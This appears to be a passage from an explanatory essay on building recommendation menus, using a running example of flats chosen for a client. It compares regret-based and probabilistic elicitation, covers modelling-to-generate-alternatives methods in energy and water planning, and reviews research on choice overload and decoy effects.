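A menu's regret guarantee holds only for the list of options used to compute it. If a flat with features (0.8, 0.8) comes on the market, the setwise max regret of x1 and x4 rises from 0.07 to 0.289. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of feasible options does not generally carry over to another, whereas a close estimate of the weights does. When the options change often, an agent may do better to learn the client's weights than to perfect a menu.

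### Limits or probabilities?

If every value of w1 is equally likely, the probabilistic method and minimax regret give the same menus of two, three and four flats. They differ only when recommending a single flat. Minimax regret then gives x5 instead of x2, which reduces the largest possible loss from 0.55 to 0.50 but raises the client's average loss by 0.150.

The two methods can pick different menus when the belief is lopsided. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that w1 is above 0.5, and thinks all values on each side of 0.5 are equally likely. The pair with the highest expected utility of selection is now x2 and x4, at 0.751. If he is wrong and the client cares only about space, she loses 0.55. Minimax regret still picks x1 and x4, because it doesn't depend on how likely such a client is.

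The probabilistic method needs a distribution, which may be hard to obtain or unavailable, and a bad one can leave some clients with nothing suitable. Minimax regret needs only limits on the weights, but it may use a place on the menu for a client who almost certainly doesn't exist. Its guarantee can also understate how good the recommendations are. Viappiani and Boutilier note that a recommender may have found the client's best option long before it can prove this.

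Mistakes are a more serious problem for minimax regret. If a client whose true w1 is 0.3 wrongly says that closeness matters at least as much as space, the agent will offer x2 and x4 and calculate a setwise max regret of zero, when she actually loses 0.171. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, say that the regret method "does not directly account for noise". An agent that uses probabilities can treat a surprising answer as a possible mistake and keep some belief in the weights it contradicts.

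The formula for setwise max regret also assumes that the client picks correctly from the menu. If she might take either x1 or x4 by mistake, her worst loss is 0.75, which is more than her worst loss with x5. Adding an option never raises the setwise max regret, so the method gives no reason to stop at five options instead of fifty. The agent has to set the length of the menu on other grounds, such as how many flats the client can sensibly compare.

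Choosing a menu took less computing time with probabilities than with minimax regret, but updating after the user's answers took more. For pairs of the 506 houses, Viappiani and Boutilier's exact search took 41 seconds with probabilities and 277 with regret. The greedy method, used with probabilities, took 0.06 seconds, and the chain of adversaries, used with regret, took 0.7. The times for the probabilistic method leave out updating the belief. Every few answers, the program had to draw a fresh sample of 50,000 possible weights, which took between 30 and 60 seconds, whereas under minimax regret it only had to add a constraint.

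Both methods compare utilities under different weights, so their results can depend on the units of utility. If w1 can only be 0.3 or 0.9, the minimax-regret flat is x2, with a maximum regret of 0.171. If the agent measures utility in units of space, it is x4. Expressing regret as a percentage of the best available utility removes this dependence, because rescaling the utilities at a given weight doesn't change the percentage. By that measure, x1 and x4 are still the best pair, with a loss of at most 9.3%. But percentages make sense only if zero utility has a definite meaning.

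Viappiani and Boutilier suggest that combining the two methods could be valuable. One simple combination is to set a limit on the setwise max regret and choose the menu with the highest expected utility of selection among those that meet it. Suppose the agent who is 98% sure about his client sets the limit at 0.1. He then has to give up the pair x2 and x4, and the best remaining pair is x1 and x4, with an expected utility of 0.747. The change lowers the expected utility by about 0.004 and reduces the largest possible loss from 0.55 to 0.07.

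## What if the person cares about something the model leaves out?

The menus described so far protect a client when the agent doesn't know how she weighs closeness against space, but not when she also cares about something he hasn't recorded. Suppose a sixth flat, x6, comes on the market with features 0.33 and 0.66. It is 0.02 worse than x1 on both features, so x1 dominates it and it is not in the Pareto set. But x6 overlooks a garden while the other five face a main road, and quiet is worth 0.1 to the client.

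Her true utility for x6 is therefore 0.08 higher than for x1 at every value of w1. x6 is the best flat for her whenever w1 is below about 0.544, but the agent will never show it to her. If he offers the whole Pareto set, he calculates a setwise max regret of zero, but a client whose w1 is 0.3 actually loses 0.08 in utility. Further questions about closeness and space won't help, because x6 doesn't rank first under any weighting of those two features.

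In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that analysts too often built models in the hope of obtaining "the answer", when the models left out important parts of the problem. Because of an omission, the best plan may be one that the model classes as inferior, so computing more of the Pareto set may not find it. Brill proposed using models to generate alternatives for people to evaluate and develop.

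If the agent can find out what is missing, he should add it to the model. Once he records quiet as a third feature, x6 joins the Pareto set. But Brill, Chang and Hopkins point out in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) that the missing issues may be qualitative, unknown, or known to decision-makers who have not revealed them.

### Searching near the optimum

*Modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA, looks for solutions that are nearly as good as the best one by the model's own measure, but very different from it in what they would have people do. Some of them may be much better on the issues that the model omits. Brill, Chang and Hopkins's method is called *Hop, Skip and Jump*. For a plan that should be cheap, it works as follows:

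1. Solve the model to find the cheapest plan.
2. Set a cost limit T somewhat above the lowest cost, for example 10% above. The extra cost allowed is the *slack*.
3. List the variables that are above zero in the cheapest plan, such as the capacity of each plant it would build. Among all feasible plans that cost no more than T, find the one in which these variables have the smallest sum.
4. Add the new plan's non-zero variables to the list and search again. Stop when the search finds nothing new.

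If K is the current list and X_b is the value of variable b, each search solves

minimise the sum of X_b over all b in K, subject to cost ≤ T and the model's original constraints.

*Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) tests the method on a regional wastewater system with 15 sources of waste, 12 possible treatment plant sites and 15 possible pipe links. With 10% slack, the method produced three plans.

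| Plan | Treatment plants | Pipes | Annual cost | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | $1,917,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | $2,076,000 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | $2,108,000 | 10.0% |

The second plan closes two of the first plan's plants and opens five others. It also replaces all nine pipes with seven new ones, although one of these is an old link with the flow reversed. If each plant or pipe added or removed counts as one difference, the two plans differ in 23 of a possible 24 ways. The later plans treat waste closer to where it arises, which costs more but may improve water quality or make the water easier to reuse, and the model included neither of these considerations.

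### How much slack to allow

Suppose the client has told the agent that her w1 is 0.3. By his measure, x1 is the best flat, with a value of 0.581. If he allows a 5% loss, he can also show her x6, at 0.561, the only other flat with a value of at least 0.552. If he allows a 10% loss, he can add x3, at 0.525.

How much slack he needs depends on how much the missing features could matter. Let h(x) be the value to her of everything about option x that the model leaves out, and suppose h differs by at most g between any two options. If x is truly the best option for her and y is the best according to the model, then u(x) + h(x) ≥ u(y) + h(y), and so

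u(y) − u(x) ≤ h(x) − h(y) ≤ g.

A slack of g is therefore always enough to include her true favourite. With quiet worth 0.1, the agent needs a slack of about 17% to be sure of including it. The 5% limit was enough for x6 only because x6 scores so little below x1 on closeness and space. A quiet flat worth 0.09 less than x1 on those features would suit her slightly better than x1, but even the 10% limit would exclude it.

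The slack also limits what she can lose. If the model leaves nothing out and she picks the worst flat within the 5% limit, she loses less than 0.03. If the agent doesn't know w1, he can apply the same limit at each possible weight and keep any flat that passes at one or more of them.

Planners often set the slack at 5 or 10% by convention, and more slack does not always produce more variety. When Chang and colleagues cut the slack to 5%, they got four plans instead of three, but the second differed from the first in only 16 ways. Raising the slack to 20% left the second plan unchanged, and the third cost only about 11% more than the minimum.

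Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, also found that the first few per cent of extra cost widened the options most. They planned investments for an industrial energy system in Germany under several scenarios for energy and carbon prices. In every scenario, a plan's cost had to be within a set percentage of the cheapest plan for that scenario. The lowest limit that any plan could meet was 2.2%. At a limit of 3.5%, the range of possible capacities for each technology was, on average, about 60% as wide as at 10%.

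Another approach is to look at how far real decisions have departed from the cheapest plan. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, cite one study that put the extra cost at 9–24% for the UK, and another that found medians above 40% for the long-term transitions of European countries. These figures are a rough guide at best, because some of the extra cost may have bought things people wanted and some may have come from poor forecasts.

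### When residents chose the design

Vågerö and colleagues also let people choose. Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard, has no power line to the mainland and is replacing its fossil-fuel energy system. The researchers computed 56,050 feasible designs that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest. They then asked 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design a system using five sliders that set investment in wind, solar, heat storage, hydrogen and imported green fuels. When a resident moved one slider, the program adjusted the limits on the others so that residents could only choose feasible designs. A display showed how the design performed on seven measures, including cost, emissions and visual impact.

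Solar power and hydrogen storage were not competitive in the cheapest design, but most residents invested considerable sums in them. Emissions were the most common priority, named by 69%, ahead of the system's vulnerability to disruption (49%) and the price of electricity (47%). Residents who called a measure a priority chose designs that did better on it, on average, than other residents' designs, except when the measure was the price of heat. This suggests they were pursuing real aims and not moving the sliders at random.

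The cost figures are harder to interpret. Half the residents chose designs that cost at least 91% more than the cheapest, but when the researchers asked how much extra cost was acceptable, the median answer was 15%. A planner who used 15% as the slack would have excluded at least half of the designs residents chose. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the cost may not have felt real to people who spent 5 to 20 minutes with the program, and that some may have expected the Norwegian government to pay. The 91% figure is therefore poor evidence of how much residents valued the other benefits.

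The study is also only a partial test of MGA's main claim. It shows that people want things that a cost model ignores, but the researchers had already thought of most of them and put them on the display. Although MGA can make up for a missing objective, it cannot produce an option that the model doesn't contain. Some residents asked for coal, nuclear or geothermal power, or for lower demand, none of which the sliders offered. The researchers had left out coal because of climate policy and nuclear power because even small reactors would be too large for the town.

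### What should count as different

With a slack of 10%, the agent can add either x3 or x6 to a menu that contains x1. If he chooses the flat that differs more from x1 in closeness and space, he will add x3 and leave out x6, the quiet flat, which is almost the same as x1 on both. To find x6, he has to compare the flats on something else, such as which street they face.

Chang and colleagues criticise an earlier filtering method for this reason. It selected solutions whose scores differed on the modelled objectives, but they wanted solutions with different decisions, such as which plants to build. The earlier advice to ignore the colour of front doors therefore holds only if the agent knows everything the client cares about, because otherwise he can't be sure which differences are safe to ignore.

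Chang and colleagues considered two simple measures of the difference between plans. One counts the variables that are above zero in one plan but not in the other, so it treats a plant of size 5 and a plant of size 1,000 on the same site as identical. The other adds up the differences in size, so one large change can score the same as many small ones. Neither accounts for the geographic distance between sites.

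The choice of measure can change the menu. The three plans in the table came from searches that minimised the capacities of listed plants and pipes. When Chang and colleagues minimised the number of listed facilities instead, the first two plans were the same, but the third was almost a copy of the first. By then the list contained every pipe and all but one of the plant sites. The search changed the cheapest plan by treating one source's waste at the unlisted site and removing the pipe that had carried it elsewhere. The method compares a new plan with all the earlier plans together, so it doesn't ensure that the new plan is very different from each of them.

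Some options differ in ways that give the decision-maker no real alternative. In Schricker and colleagues' study, much of the apparent freedom to vary capacities came from installing surplus equipment that the system would hardly ever run. A program that compares capacities would count two designs as different even if they differed only by an idle boiler. As a partial remedy, Chang and colleagues suggest including cost in the search objective with a small weight, so that the search does not add facilities merely because the cost slack allows it.

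### Whether a few solutions represent the rest

Even if the solutions on a menu differ in useful ways, the search may have missed others that matter more. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels made with electricity, warns of this risk in methods that produce only a handful of alternatives. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) criticize Hop, Skip and Jump and similar methods for not measuring how much of the near-optimal set they have explored.

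They improve on a method from *ORACLE* (2025) that does provide such a measure. In a linear model, any mixture of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal, so the designs found so far and their mixtures form an inner region. The searches also rule out areas that contain no near-optimal designs, leaving an outer region. The program finds the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one, then looks for the near-optimal design closest to that point. Each search enlarges the inner region with a new design, shrinks the outer region, or does both. The program stops when the largest gap between the two regions is below a chosen tolerance. Every near-optimal design is then within that tolerance of a known design or a mixture of known designs.

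Finding the farthest point was the slow step in the original method. In a test on a model of Europe's electricity system, this step took more than eight hours by the 94th round. Hajikazemi and Steinke proved that the farthest point is always at a corner of the outer region, so their program checks only the corners. With this change, the step never took more than seven seconds over 247 rounds.

The guarantee applies only to the quantities the analyst chooses to track, which in this test were the total capacities of six generation and two storage technologies. Two designs with the same total wind capacity count as the same even if they put the turbines in different places. A resident may care only about the turbines near her home. The guarantee also depends on mixtures of options, which are no use to a renter.

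A large set of designs also needs more work before it can serve as a menu. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, generated 260 designs for Portugal within 10% of the lowest cost, varying both the technologies and their locations. They propose letting people pick favourites from such a set, identifying the features that make those favourites unusual, and running a second search for more designs like them. In their test, the second search produced more designs that matched the preferences. But they had assumed those preferences, using interviews as a guide, and a program had picked the favourites, so the test can't show whether real people would pick designs that reveal what they care about.

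### Several good actions at each step

A doctor treating a patient makes a series of decisions, each depending on how the patient has responded so far. A policy for such decisions normally names one action for each situation. Milani Fard and Pineau argue in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014, first published in 2011) that this leaves the user too little room for judgement. Their policies offer several actions in each situation while keeping the user's decisions near-optimal overall. In a web navigation task, people who received hints from such a policy did better than either people or a program working alone.

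Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, applied the idea to medicine. Several treatments may offer almost the same chance of survival but differ in side effects or in how the patient feels about them. Their algorithm learns which actions are nearly equivalent and lets the clinician and patient choose among them based on things it doesn't model. In simulations and on a real clinical task, it found near-equivalent actions that Tang and colleagues considered meaningful. These results don't show whether clinicians make better decisions with such a menu.

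Small losses can add up over many decisions. Suppose a doctor makes ten decisions, and each menu includes every treatment that keeps at least 95% of the patient's best chance of survival still available. If she takes the worst treatment on the menu every time, the patient's chance could fall to about 60% of what it could have been. To limit the total loss to 5%, the program could allow a loss of only about 0.5% at each decision, but that might leave very little choice. It could instead track how much of the 5% she has used. If she takes the best treatment in the first nine decisions, the whole 5% is still available for the tenth.

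The energy planners faced the same problem, because all the investments in a plan share one limit on extra cost. Schricker and colleagues fixed one investment at a time and measured how much that narrowed the range of the others. Surplus capacity narrowed the remaining choices more than capacity the system would use, probably because it takes up part of the allowed extra cost without saving much elsewhere.

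## What can be learned from the choice a person makes?

A client who picks x1 from a menu of x1 and x4 may sign the lease that afternoon, or she may say that she prefers x1 but would like to see more. In the second case, the agent can infer from her choice that her w1 is below about 0.511 and use this to decide what to show her next. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a shopping program, CritiqueShop, in which every screen works this way. When a shopper clicks "I like this" beside a product, it becomes the new current recommendation, and the program updates its model of her preferences. She may buy or leave at any moment, so each screen has to contain good products and also be a useful question. These two aims seem likely to conflict.

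### How much a question is worth

To value a menu as a question, the agent works out how good his next recommendation will be once he has the answer. That recommendation can be any available flat, including one that was not on the menu. If he has probabilities, he uses the *expected posterior utility*:

EPU(S) = sum over x in S of P(she picks x) · [max over y of EU(y given that she picks x)].

Suppose every value of w1 is equally likely and he asks about x3 and x5. This is the worst pair to offer as a menu. Its expected utility of selection (EUS), the average utility she gets if she has to take one of the two, is 0.507. But the two flats tie at w1 = 0.474, so her answer divides the possible weights almost in half. He can then recommend x1 if she picks x3, for an average utility of 0.602, or x4 if she picks x5, for an average of 0.737. Asking therefore gives an average utility of 0.673, 0.123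 more than recommending x2 without asking. The only better pair to ask about is x1 and x4, at 0.674, which is also the best menu.

If the agent knows only limits on the weights, then for each possible answer he finds the flat with the smallest max regret, and he values the question by the largest of these regrets. For x3 and x5 this value is 0.07, although the pair's setwise max regret, the most she could lose by having to take one of them, is 0.50. No pair scores lower than 0.07 as a question, and x1 and x4 score 0.07 both as a question and as a menu.

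### Why the best menu is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if the client makes no mistakes, the best menu of k options is also the best single question that asks her to pick from k options. They proved this for regret in 2009 and for probabilities in 2010.

The proof starts with any question S and replaces each option the client might pick with the one the agent would recommend after hearing that choice. This gives a new menu, T(S). When S consists of x3 and x5, T(S) consists of x1 and x4.

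If the agent asks question S, the client's answer determines which option in T(S) she gets. If he shows her T(S) instead, she can take that option or a better one. For example, a client with w1 = 0.5 would pick x5 over x3, and the agent would then recommend x4, worth 0.500 to her. If he offered her x1 and x4 directly, she would take x1, worth 0.515. Showing T(S) as a menu is therefore worth at least as much as asking S.

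A menu is also worth at least as much as a question as it is as a menu, because the agent can always recommend whatever she picked. If S* is the best menu of k options, it follows that

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*).

No question S is better than S*. If S is S*, all four quantities are equal, so the best menu has the same value in both roles. The regret proof has the same steps, with losses in place of utilities.

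When the client picks an option from the best menu, that option is already the best recommendation the agent could make given what he learns from her choice. She can take it or ask to see more, and the agent doesn't need to know beforehand which she will do.

However, one of the best questions can still make a poor menu. By the regret measure, x3 and x5 are as good a question as x1 and x4, but a client who had to take x3 or x5 could lose 0.50.

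The proof also applies when S contains flats that don't exist, because T(S) replaces them with real ones. So for any question about invented flats, some question about real flats is at least as useful for the next recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice because behavioural researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

### Query iteration

The search method called *query iteration* repeats this replacement step, and the earlier local search for menus with low regret was one version of it. In the version with probabilities, the agent replaces each option with the one that has the highest expected utility given that the person chose the original option. He stops when the menu's EUS no longer improves. Starting from x1 and x3, he reaches the best pair in two rounds.

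| Menu | Value as a menu | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| x2, x3 | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

The search can stop too early. For instance, a menu containing only x2 never changes, because x2 is already the best single recommendation. To avoid this, Viappiani and Boutilier start with the best single option, then draw weights at random from the belief and add the option that is best under those weights. If that option doesn't beat everything already on the menu, they draw again.

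The equivalence also saves computing time. To value a question directly, a program has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer, which it does not need to do for a menu. In Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 timings, an exact search of 187 options took 1,815 seconds when it valued questions directly and 405 seconds when it looked for the best menu. Query iteration took 0.15 seconds, though it does not guarantee the best result.

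### Two questions, and wrong answers

The theorem considers only the next recommendation. If the agent can ask two questions, x1 and x2 are a better pair to start with than x1 and x4. If the agent starts with x1 and x4 and the client picks x1, the most useful second question is x1 or x3. That question can't identify a client with w1 between 0.466 and 0.511, who would like x2 best and could lose up to 0.047. Starting with x1 and x2, the agent can follow with x1 and x3 or with x2 and x4 and always find the client's favourite. This start is worth 0.672 after one question and 0.684 after two, compared with 0.674 and 0.683 for x1 and x4. The difference is tiny here, and Viappiani and Boutilier consider planning a whole sequence of questions impractical for any nontrivial problem.

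Mistakes also weaken the result. Under the constant-error model, in which the client picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the best menu of *at most* k options is still the best question of at most k options. The "at most" is needed because the agent might recommend the same flat after two different answers, which leaves T(S) with fewer options than S. Adding any flat to make up the difference does no harm if the client makes no mistakes, but it can if she does.

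The result is only approximate with logistic errors, which are more common when two options are close in value. The best menu's EUS is at most Δ below the value of the best question, where Δ is the earlier limit on how much such errors can cost. When γ is 1, which makes mistakes very frequent, the best menu is x1 and x2, worth 0.555, and the best question is x3 and x4, worth 0.570. Her answer to that question is more reliable because x3 and x4 are so different. The agent recommends x1 if she picks x3, and x2 if she picks x4. But if she had to live in the flat she picked, the pair would be worth only 0.502, less than x2 alone, so the agent has to know whether she is choosing a flat or answering a question. The gain is small either way, since even the best question is worth only 0.020 more than recommending x2 without asking her anything.

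### Tests on simulated users

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users with randomly drawn weights. In each round, the program showed a menu, the user picked an option, and the program updated its belief about the weights. The table gives results for a database of 187 student flats with ten features each, and each row is an average over 20 to 50 users. When the program represented its belief as limits on the weights, it chose menus using the chain of adversaries, with or without query iteration. When it used probabilities, it built menus by adding options greedily.

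| Belief | Flats per menu | Mistakes | Rounds until the recommended flat was the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 3 | None | About 25 |
| Limits | 5 | None | About 10 |
| Probabilities | 2 | None | 10 to 15 |
| Probabilities | 3 | Few (γ = 20) | About 5 |
| Probabilities | 3 | More (γ = 5) | About 12 |

With limits, the program took longer to prove that it had found the best flat. It needed about 35 rounds with three flats per menu and about 20 with five. Showing the three flats with the smallest individual max regrets worked much worse. For the first 35 rounds, it reduced the minimax regret no faster than showing three flats at random, and it took about 50 rounds to bring that regret to zero.

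Choosing the best question at each step did not always produce the best sequence of questions. On an artificial list of 81 products, computing the exact minimax-regret pair each time began to do worse than query iteration after about 20 questions. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many pairs had the same regret, which left no way to pick the more informative one. On the database of 506 houses, when users made frequent mistakes, greedy selection got stuck on an inferior house in a few runs, while query iteration did well. They concluded that greedy selection's theoretical guarantees may not be enough in practice.

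These results probably overstate how well the methods would work with real people. The users' utility functions had exactly the form built into the programs, and the programs that used probabilities started with the distribution from which the experimenters had drawn the users' weights. The simulated users never got tired or changed their minds. Few people looking for a flat would answer 25 menus, though some might answer five.

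### When the chooser steers the search

Interactive optimisation methods differ in how the chooser shows what she wants. Some of the older ones that *ParetoChat* reviews use a menu. In a procedure that Steuer and Choo published in 1983, the chooser picks one solution from a sample of Pareto-optimal ones, and the program then samples from a narrower range of weights. In other methods, she gives directions. In a *reference-point* method, she states the level she would like each objective to reach, and the program looks for a solution near those levels. In NIMBUS, she looks at one solution and says which objectives should improve, which can stay as they are and which may get worse.

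ParetoChat, a system from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, lets users write requests in ordinary language. A large language model translates each request into settings for a conventional optimisation program, which computes a solution. The system then explains the result and asks the user what they think.

In a demonstration, a user wanted to balance the cost of a set of deliveries against the average delivery time. The system proposed a plan that cost €9,000 and averaged 36 minutes. She asked for something closer to 30 minutes and got a plan that averaged 34 minutes and cost €25,000. She said the cost had risen too much and asked for something in between. The system then searched only between the two plans and found one that averaged 35 minutes and cost €14,000, which she saved.

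If her utility is a weighted sum of cost and time, her refusal to pay €16,000 more to save two minutes means that a minute is worth less than €8,000 to her. ParetoChat doesn't calculate limits like this. It gives the earlier conversation to the language model as context for the next request. This lets the system handle remarks that would be hard to turn into a constraint, but it keeps no explicit record of which weights are still possible, so it can't work out which plan would be the most informative to show next. The language model also translated some requests wrongly when the system was applied to past courier assignments, and *ParetoChat* recommends showing users the settings so that they can correct them.

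ParetoChat's comparative tests also used a simulated decision-maker, played by a second language model. This model saw a score for each solution but not the formula that produced it, and was instructed to explore at first and then concentrate on the kinds of solution that scored well. On standard problems with two to four objectives, ParetoChat needed fewer solutions than reference-point and NIMBUS programs, but the quality of its results was less consistent. Part of the difference in the number of solutions may come from the test design, since ParetoChat returned one solution per request and NIMBUS up to four. ParetoChat's results improved with more rounds. Because the simulated decision-maker received an exact score for every solution, the tests show how well the system searches but provide little evidence about whether people can recognise or describe what they want.

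### What small menus cannot reveal

An online platform may offer millions of items but show only a few at a time. Chierichetti, Giacchini and Kumar show in *PNAS Nexus* that this limits what the platform can learn, however many choices it records. Even with complete knowledge of users' preferences within sets of up to k items, it can predict their preferences only in sets of up to about k² items, or about a hundred if it shows ten at a time. In larger sets it may fail to identify the best items. In some of the researchers' examples, millions of users favour one item, but the platform can find it no more reliably than by guessing. They call these items "hidden gems" and report that such items exist in real datasets of moderate size.

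A *random utility model* helps to explain how choices from small sets can be misleading. As *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023) describes it, each user's choice works as if she drew a ranking of all the items at random and took the highest-ranked one on the menu. Suppose an agent with many clients has three flats, A, B and C, and shows them only in pairs. In one town, half the clients rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, the rankings B, A, C; B, C, A; A, C, B; and C, A, B are equally common. In both towns, clients split evenly over every pair. But B is nobody's favourite in the first town and the favourite of half the clients in the second. The agent can't tell the towns apart until he shows all three flats together. (Three is fewer than 2², so predictions for sets smaller than k² need not be exact.)

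This problem arises because the clients have different tastes. If one client has a fixed ranking and makes no mistakes, the agent can work out her whole ranking by showing her pairs of flats. With many clients, he can still avoid the problem if he is right that their utility is a weighted sum of known features. Once he knows how their weights are distributed, he can predict how often they would choose each flat from any menu. Those predictions can be wrong if many clients care about something he hasn't recorded, such as quiet. In these examples, a platform with a hidden gem already knows everything it can learn from menus of the current size, so collecting more choices from them wouldn't help it find the gem. It would need larger menus or other information about the items and the people choosing them.

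## How well do people choose from a menu, and can it mislead them?

The best length for a menu depends on how often the client chooses wrongly. In the earlier example, if she picked each inferior flat 10% of the time, two flats were worth more to her than five. For 25 years, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied *choice overload*, or whether people who face a long list choose worse, like their choice less, or give up without choosing. Researchers have also studied how the other options on a list, and their order, can push people towards a particular option. This matters most when the person drawing up the menu profits from it.

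### Twenty-four jams

In the best-known experiment, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, shoppers at an upmarket Californian grocery passed a tasting table that held either 24 jams or 6. Of those who passed, 60% stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one, or about 2% and 12% of everyone who walked past. The flavours were exotic, so few shoppers would have arrived with a favourite.

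Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 of them, with 5,036 participants. They expressed each result as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the large-set and small-set groups in standard deviations, where positive values mean overload. The jam study had a *d* of 0.77. The average across all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. A repeat of the jam study with 504 people, again comparing 6 jams with 24, also gave 0.02. Published articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, which suggests that journals favoured the surprising result.

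The results vary widely around the average, more than chance alone would readily explain. Some experiments in the analysis varied the conditions as well as the number of options, and the effect changed with the conditions.

| Options compared | Condition | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Chooser had described an ideal chocolate first | −0.36 |
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Chooser had not | 0.72 |
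| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute listed | −0.12 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | Six attributes listed | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These samples ranged from 21 to 80 people, so the individual figures are rough. But the results suggest that overload depends on how well people know their own tastes and how much they have to read in the time available.

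In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants. They identified four conditions that affect overload: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to choose or only to browse. Once they took these into account, the overall effect of offering more options was significant, contrary to the 2010 analysis.

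Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that findings disagree because satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, with a peak that differs between people and tasks. Suppose satisfaction drops with the square of the distance from an ideal number of options. If that number is 10, people are more satisfied with a set of 6 than a set of 24, and the experimenter finds overload. If it is 20, they are more satisfied with the set of 24. If it is 15, both sets are nine away from it and the experimenter finds no difference. The same experiment can therefore give any of these three results, and averaging them would hide the effect.

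Zhang and Xu show mathematically that the conflicting results would be unlikely if more options always helped or always hurt. This evidence is indirect, because nearly all the experiments compared only two set sizes and could not trace a whole curve. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for a curve across experiments, but the one they found explained only 2% of the variation. This does not refute Zhang and Xu, because a peak that varies between experiments would not show up as a single curve.

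### Menus of three to seven

Little of this research tests the menus that a recommender would draw up. In the 50 experiments, the small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34, and no large set had fewer than ten. A menu of three to seven flats therefore resembles the small sets, which did not overload people. The experiments give an agent some reason to avoid showing thirty flats to a hurried client, but he can't learn from them whether seven are worse than three.

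Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested short lists on about 1.6 million people in an experiment with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reported in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*. When a shopper asked a seller about a product but did not buy it within five minutes, an automated message recommended that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. People were most likely to buy something from the message when it showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the drop was larger for expensive items and during the working week.

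Two may not be the best number of options for a client who has asked for help. Long and colleagues attribute up to 64% of the drop to people who never clicked on a product. A longer message put them off before they had looked at any, but someone who visits a letting agent has already started looking. The experiment also measured sales, which are a poor guide to how well people chose, because a shopper who bought nothing may have decided correctly that none of the products was worth the price.

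Clicks can mislead in a similar way. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations of research articles. Lists of ten drew twice as many clicks as single recommendations, so each article on a list of ten received about a fifth as many clicks as an article recommended alone. The paper treats this drop in clicks per article as a sign that users might quickly feel overloaded. But a reader who wants only one article will click once however long the list is, so the rate per article will fall even if she finds the longer list more useful.

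People sometimes do better with more options. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave more than 2,248 people £2.50 each to keep or donate, and varied how many UK charities they could choose from. Offering more charities improved the donations and the donors' experience. Yeganloo and colleagues conclude that the donors had suffered from too little choice. Many donors may already have had a cause in mind, which would fit the finding that people with clear preferences cope well with large sets of options.

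That finding is encouraging for a menu of flats, because the client gains most from a menu when she knows how she weighs space against commute, and this is also when overload is least likely. But Zhang and Xu note that choosing is easier when one option dominates the rest. A menu built by the methods described earlier seldom has such an option, because the recommender has already removed the dominated options. To choose between the best pair, x1 and x4, the client has to weigh a lot of space against a short commute. Five flats selected this way may be harder to compare than five picked at random.

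The number of attributes matters too. Early research on information overload measured the load by multiplying the number of options by the number of attributes. By that measure, three flats with four attributes give the client 12 figures, and seven flats with nine attributes give her 63. An agent worried about overload could leave out attributes that hardly differ between the flats before removing any flats.

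None of these studies measures regret in the sense used here. Researchers didn't know which option was best for each person, so they usually recorded whether people chose an option, how satisfied they said they were, or how much they consumed. We therefore can't use the results to estimate the error rates in the formulas.

### Decoys

Even on a short menu, adding an option that nobody wants may change what people choose. Suppose we add a flat with features 0.9 and 0 to the menu of x1 and x4. It has no more space than x4 and is further from work, so x4 dominates it, but x1 does not. A client who never makes mistakes will choose the same flat as before. But in 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto reported that adding such an option, now called a *decoy*, made people more likely to choose the one that dominated it.

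The decoy effect violates *regularity*, the principle that adding an option cannot make any existing option more popular. Regularity holds in both the constant-error and logistic models, so neither can produce the effect.

Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the decoy effect. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that it depends largely on describing every attribute with a number. It did not usually appear when people tasted a drink or saw the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. Yang and Lynn also had little success producing it with pictures and verbal descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice which option dominates it and do not already have a strong preference. Simonson objected that the failed studies often hadn't made the dominance obvious.

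Given the replies, the effect is narrower than its reputation, but it may still occur with an evaluated menu. Such a menu usually describes options with numbers, in a table where a reader can easily see that one flat is worse than another on every feature. Removing dominated options, as the earlier filters do, also removes decoys of this kind.

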